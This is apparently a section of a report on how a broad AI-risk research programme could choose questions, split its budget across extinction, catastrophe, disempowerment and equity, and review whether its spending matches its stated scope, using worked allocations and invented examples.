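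However, low spending is a weak sign of a good opportunity if other funders are well informed and want similar things. They may have looked at the problem and found little they could do. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* suggests looking for problems that people neglect for reasons unrelated to how much good more work would do. There are plausible reasons like this at both ends of a broad agenda. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* suggests that economists may struggle to publish work on existential catastrophe because their field prefers trade-offs to all-or-nothing outcomes. People harmed by unfair systems often have little money or influence to get research done.

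### Five questions

These questions cover each outcome in turn, and the last serves several at once.

| Outcome | Question | Decision it could change | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | If a pandemic killed 99 per cent of people, could isolated groups avoid infection for five years? | Whether to pay for refuges or for earlier detection of new viruses | Studies of islands and remote bases, and tests of how long supplies last |
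| Survivable global catastrophe | How often do military officers catch false claims that a chatbot has added to an intelligence report? | Whether armed forces should require a second source before acting | Timed exercises with planted errors |
| Disempowerment | When a government stops depending on taxes from wages, which institutions keep it answerable to citizens? | Which rules to pass before AI replaces much human work | Comparisons of countries before and after they found oil |
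| Equity | Does hiring software that passes its seller's bias test still reject more qualified applicants from some groups? | Whether a regulator should accept sellers' tests | Independent audits with matched applications |
| Several | When an automated system cuts people off from their money, vote or home, how quickly can they get a human being to reverse it? | Whether to create a legal right of appeal to a person | Test appeals and official records from several countries |

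The question on disempowerment is a narrower version of one in *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, which asks whether AI creates a "resource curse dynamic" and what could prevent it. Nobody can observe this effect of AI directly until AI does much more of the work, but there are decades of data on oil states. Political economists have already studied those data closely, so the new work would be to find out which lessons apply to AI. For the question on officers, the programme should first ask whether armed forces already run such exercises and keep the results secret.

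The last question is based on *Conditional Trees*, a forecasting study in which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would shift their forecast of extinction. The most informative question was about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual.

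The second most informative question, about disempowerment, was whether AI systems in some country would, by 2030, do something like keep at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens out of a national election or freeze assets belonging to at least 1 per cent of the population for over a year. Such an event would be unfair to the people affected, take away their means of objecting, and lead these forecasters to revise their estimates of extinction risk. Research on appeals therefore bears on equity, disempowerment and extinction, even though a frozen bank account is not in itself an extinction risk.

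The evidence for that link is weak because it comes from eight people making difficult forecasts quickly. The study measured changes in belief, and a question can change what forecasters believe without changing what anyone does. One reader pointed out that such an event might even reduce the risk by frightening governments into action. The process also took a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews, so a small programme might adapt the idea and write one or two questions per interview.

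### Four rules for dividing a budget

The simplest rule is to spend everything on the best option. Investors diversify to avoid ruin, but as Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* points out, a philanthropist who backs the wrong project does not go bankrupt and can take bigger risks. If each dollar does as much good as the last, money spent on the second-best option does less good than it could have. The rule also suits small teams, which need to concentrate their effort. But it depends heavily on the ranking being right. If two options score 51 and 49, a small scoring error can send the whole budget to the wrong one.

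Spending usually has diminishing returns, which is the main argument for dividing a budget by expected value. Holden Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification (2016)* estimates that, in causes such as AI risk, giving ten times as much might accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose this holds for ten options, and a tenth of the budget achieves 1 unit of good on each of nine and 5 units on the best. Spreading the money evenly achieves 14 units, while putting it all on the best achieves 10. If the best option were more than nine times as good as the others, putting all the money on it would achieve more. Karnofsky accepts that the argument fails if one option is better by orders of magnitude, as many longtermists believe preventing extinction is. His estimate is also an intuition, though it is hard to dispute that a large funder's returns diminish.

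Both of these rules need a common scale for all four outcomes. Worldview diversification avoids this need by dividing the money among moral views and spending each share by that view's standards. Coefficient Giving takes this approach because it doubts there is a neutral way to compare, for example, a view centred on people alive today with one centred on the distant future. It allocates money according to how credible it finds each view overall, without a precise formula.

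Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss a more exact, philosophical version of this idea, in which someone with 60 per cent confidence in a moral theory should spend 60 per cent of their resources as that theory recommends. Maximising expected value rarely has this result. In their example, a donor is 60 per cent confident in a theory on which deworming pills do five times as much good as soup kitchens, and 40 per cent confident in one on which the reverse is true. A dollar has an expected value of 3.4 units if spent on deworming and 2.6 if spent on soup kitchens, so a donor who maximises expected value gives everything to deworming.

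Dividing money by moral view also prevents an unlikely theory from determining the whole budget just because it implies enormous stakes. The drawback is that a theory held with 1 per cent confidence gets only 1 per cent of the money even if the stakes really are enormous. In *A bargaining theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt considered a related approach in which moral theories bargain with one another. They found it somewhat less prone to letting one high-stakes theory dominate, but tentatively concluded that maximising expected value is better.

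A budget divided among moral views may be divided differently among outcomes. A view that gives weight only to people alive today still supports preventing extinction, because extinction would kill all of them. A programme that allocated 40 per cent of its budget according to this view might therefore spend much less than 40 per cent on equity.

Separate budgets can also work against each other. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) argues that separate budgets lead a funder to value the same things inconsistently. In an invented case, the extinction team backs a policy that lowers the risk of extinction by one unit but causes 100 unfair job rejections. The equity team backs another that prevents 10 unfair rejections but raises the risk by one unit. Each team does well by its own standard, but together they leave the risk unchanged and cause 90 more unfair rejections.

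Kaczmarek and colleagues would treat each theory as the owner of its share of the money, free to make any deal that both sides prefer to acting alone. In one of their examples, half of a fortune goes to a charity that increases births and half to one that prevents them, so the two halves cancel out. Malaria nets would be a better use of the money under both theories, and a deal would allow it to be spent on them. In an AI programme, a team lobbying for open release and a team lobbying for restriction might agree to pay for better defences instead.

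A guaranteed floor sets a minimum level of funding for each outcome and leaves the rest to judgement. In 2018, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) expected to recommend that at least half its available money go to work on the long-term future, about 10 per cent to what it called straightforward charity, and at least $50 million a year each to policy and to scientific research. A floor keeps staff and knowledge in place in case the programme's priorities change, and outsiders can easily check whether the programme has kept to it. But the level is somewhat arbitrary, and a team with guaranteed money may spend it on weak projects.

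### An illustrative allocation

Suppose a programme has 100 units to spend and gives weights of 50 to extinction, 20 to survivable catastrophe, 20 to disempowerment and 10 to equity. Each weight combines how much the outcome matters with how much difference research can make to it.

If returns are constant, extinction gets all 100 units because a unit spent there does the most good. But research seldom works like that. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields with many different problems. Researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, so each doubling of resources brings about the same gain. The programme should then choose its spending to maximise

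*V = Σ w ln(x + o)*

where, for each outcome, *w* is the weight, *x* is what the programme spends and *o* is what others already spend on the same questions. The best split makes *w/(x + o)* equal for every outcome that gets money. With no outside spending, the shares match the weights. The other rows of the table change one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Extinction | Catastrophe | Disempowerment | Equity |
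|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant returns | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithmic returns | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Others spend 60 on equity | 55.6 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 0 |
| Only 5 of that 60 is relevant | 52.5 | 21 | 21 | 5.5 |
| 5 relevant, and others spend 200 on extinction | 0 | 42 | 42 | 16 |
| Square-root returns, no outside spending | 73.5 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 2.9 |

If others already spend 60 units on equity, the programme's first unit there would be worth 10/60, or about 0.17. The last unit spent on each of the other outcomes is worth 0.9, so equity gets nothing. But suppose the 60 units mostly pay for AI tools for social workers, while the programme wants to audit hiring software. If only 5 of those units go to such audits, equity gets 5.5 units from the programme. The programme funds equity only if fewer than about 11 of the 60 units count as relevant. So the decision to run a broad programme can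 depend on how someone classifies other people's grants.

The same rule has to apply to every outcome. The programme could easily count all the money that foundations spend on fairness but overlook what others spend on extinction, which recent funding figures suggest is now much larger. If others spend 200 relevant units on extinction and 5 on equity, the programme should spend nothing on extinction. That result also depends on which outside spending counts as relevant, because much of it may go to testing models while the programme wants to study how people would survive a pandemic.

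The split also depends on how returns change as resources increase. Cotton-Barratt cites a study that found logarithmic returns in mature scientific fields but square-root returns in new ones, where returns diminish more slowly. With square-root returns, extinction's share rises to 73.5 units and equity's falls to 2.9. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy assumed returns that diminish even more slowly for the health charities GiveWell recommends. On that assumption, extinction would get about 84 units and equity about 1. Some work has increasing returns, at least for a while. For example, a campaign for a new law may achieve nothing until it wins a majority.

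Logarithmic returns also favour breadth for a purely mathematical reason. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the formula assigns infinite value to the first bit of work on an untouched problem and allocates some effort to every such outcome, however low its weight. But Cotton-Barratt claims only that the law holds over a reasonable range. A planner who counts all future generations might also give extinction a weight of 5,000 instead of 50, in which case logarithmic returns would allocate 99 of the 100 units to extinction and 0.2 to equity.

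If others spend money only on equity, a floor of 10 units for equity would restore the 50, 20, 20 and 10 split, however much they spend. If all 60 outside units are relevant, this does as much harm as losing about 8 units of the budget. If only 5 are relevant, the floor does better than leaving equity with nothing. On these numbers, a floor this high is worthwhile as insurance only if the planner is at least about 84 per cent sure that the outside money misses the programme's questions. A lower floor would do less harm. The stronger reason for a floor is that it stops a programme from abandoning an outcome without noticing.

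### Comparing the programme with its promises

The review should compare the stated scope with spending, staff and publications, because each of these can mislead when taken alone. In this invented case, a programme promised the 50, 20, 20 and 10 split:

| | Promised share | Share of spending | Researchers (of 20) | Papers (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 50% | 68% | 13 | 17 |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 19% | 4 | 6 |
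| Disempowerment | 20% | 12% | 3 | 4 |
| Equity | 10% | 1% | 0 | 3 |

The programme published three papers on equity, the promised tenth of its total, but nobody there has the job of studying it. The papers are probably short pieces by people whose main work is on something else. Auditing the agenda's text would not reveal this either if equity has its own heading there. To be honest about its scope, the programme should either hire someone to work on equity and give them a budget, or drop equity from its stated scope and tell readers which groups study it.

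Spending can also drift towards whatever funders want. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute said that what it worked on would depend partly on what it could get funding for. Drift can happen even when each grant is reasonable on its own, so reviewers have to look at several years of grants together. The programme could ask each funder to leave a fixed share of its grant, perhaps 15 per cent, for questions the programme chooses. If funders refuse, it can at least publish a list of the questions it wanted to study but could not pay for. It may also have to turn down money for work that would crowd out everything else.

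A broad programme can become narrow without dropping any topic if researchers learn that proposals that mention extinction do better. A study of biased hiring then becomes a study of how bias weakens society's resistance to catastrophe, although nobody has tested the link. Reviewers can ask whether the team would continue if the work had no effect on the risk of extinction. If not, the project belongs under extinction, and the programme should judge it by how well it supports the link to extinction risk. If the team would continue, it should name equity as the main outcome and measure success by the fall in unfair rejections. Each project should count towards only one outcome in the table, even if it helps with several.

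The opposite failure is having too few people on each question. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute found that so few researchers worked on the long-term risks of nanotechnology that journals struggled to find reviewers. One of its papers was published after review by one person instead of the usual two or three, and journals asked its director to review papers by his own co-author. To prevent this, a programme could require, for example, at least three researchers on each question, and close or hand over any question for which it can't find them. Coefficient Giving goes further and will delay entering a field until it finds the right person to lead the work.

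Reviews also need enough time between them. Reviewers can check spending every year, but a question that needs five years of research will look like a failure after one. Coefficient Giving commits money to a new fund for several years, then periodically decides whether to expand it, turn it into a separate organisation or wind it down. Grantees get help with the transition if the fund closes.

### Specialised teams in a broad field

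A budget split that looks sensible for a large funder can be useless for a small team. Under the 50, 20, 20 and 10 percent split, a six-person institute would have three people on extinction, 1.2 each on catastrophe and disempowerment, and 0.6 on equity. A funder supporting 60 researchers could have a team of 30, two teams of 12 and a team of 6. Coefficient Giving recommends diversification only for large amounts of money, and thinks it can make sense for smaller donors to focus on a single area.

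A field can therefore be broad even if every team in it is narrow. The security company Irregular similarly concludes in *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, its agenda for AI security as a whole, that many of the most important priorities are among the hardest to carry out and that no single organisation can take them all on. Specialised teams can hire people with deep expertise, check one another's work and build a reputation among people who know the subject. They can still run joint projects on problems that bridge their specialisms.

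Teams may all neglect the same topic because each assumes that another is covering it. Suppose ten institutes each spend 6 units of money on equity research. Each sees that the others spend 54 units in total, reasonably decides that this is enough, and moves its own 6 units to extinction research. If they all do this in the same year, spending on equity falls from 60 units to zero.

Someone has to track who is working on which questions across the whole field, and a large funder or a government is best placed to do it. It could publish a yearly list with staff numbers and ask institutes to give notice before they drop a question. An institute could then reasonably study only extinction, provided the list shows a properly staffed team working on equity elsewhere.
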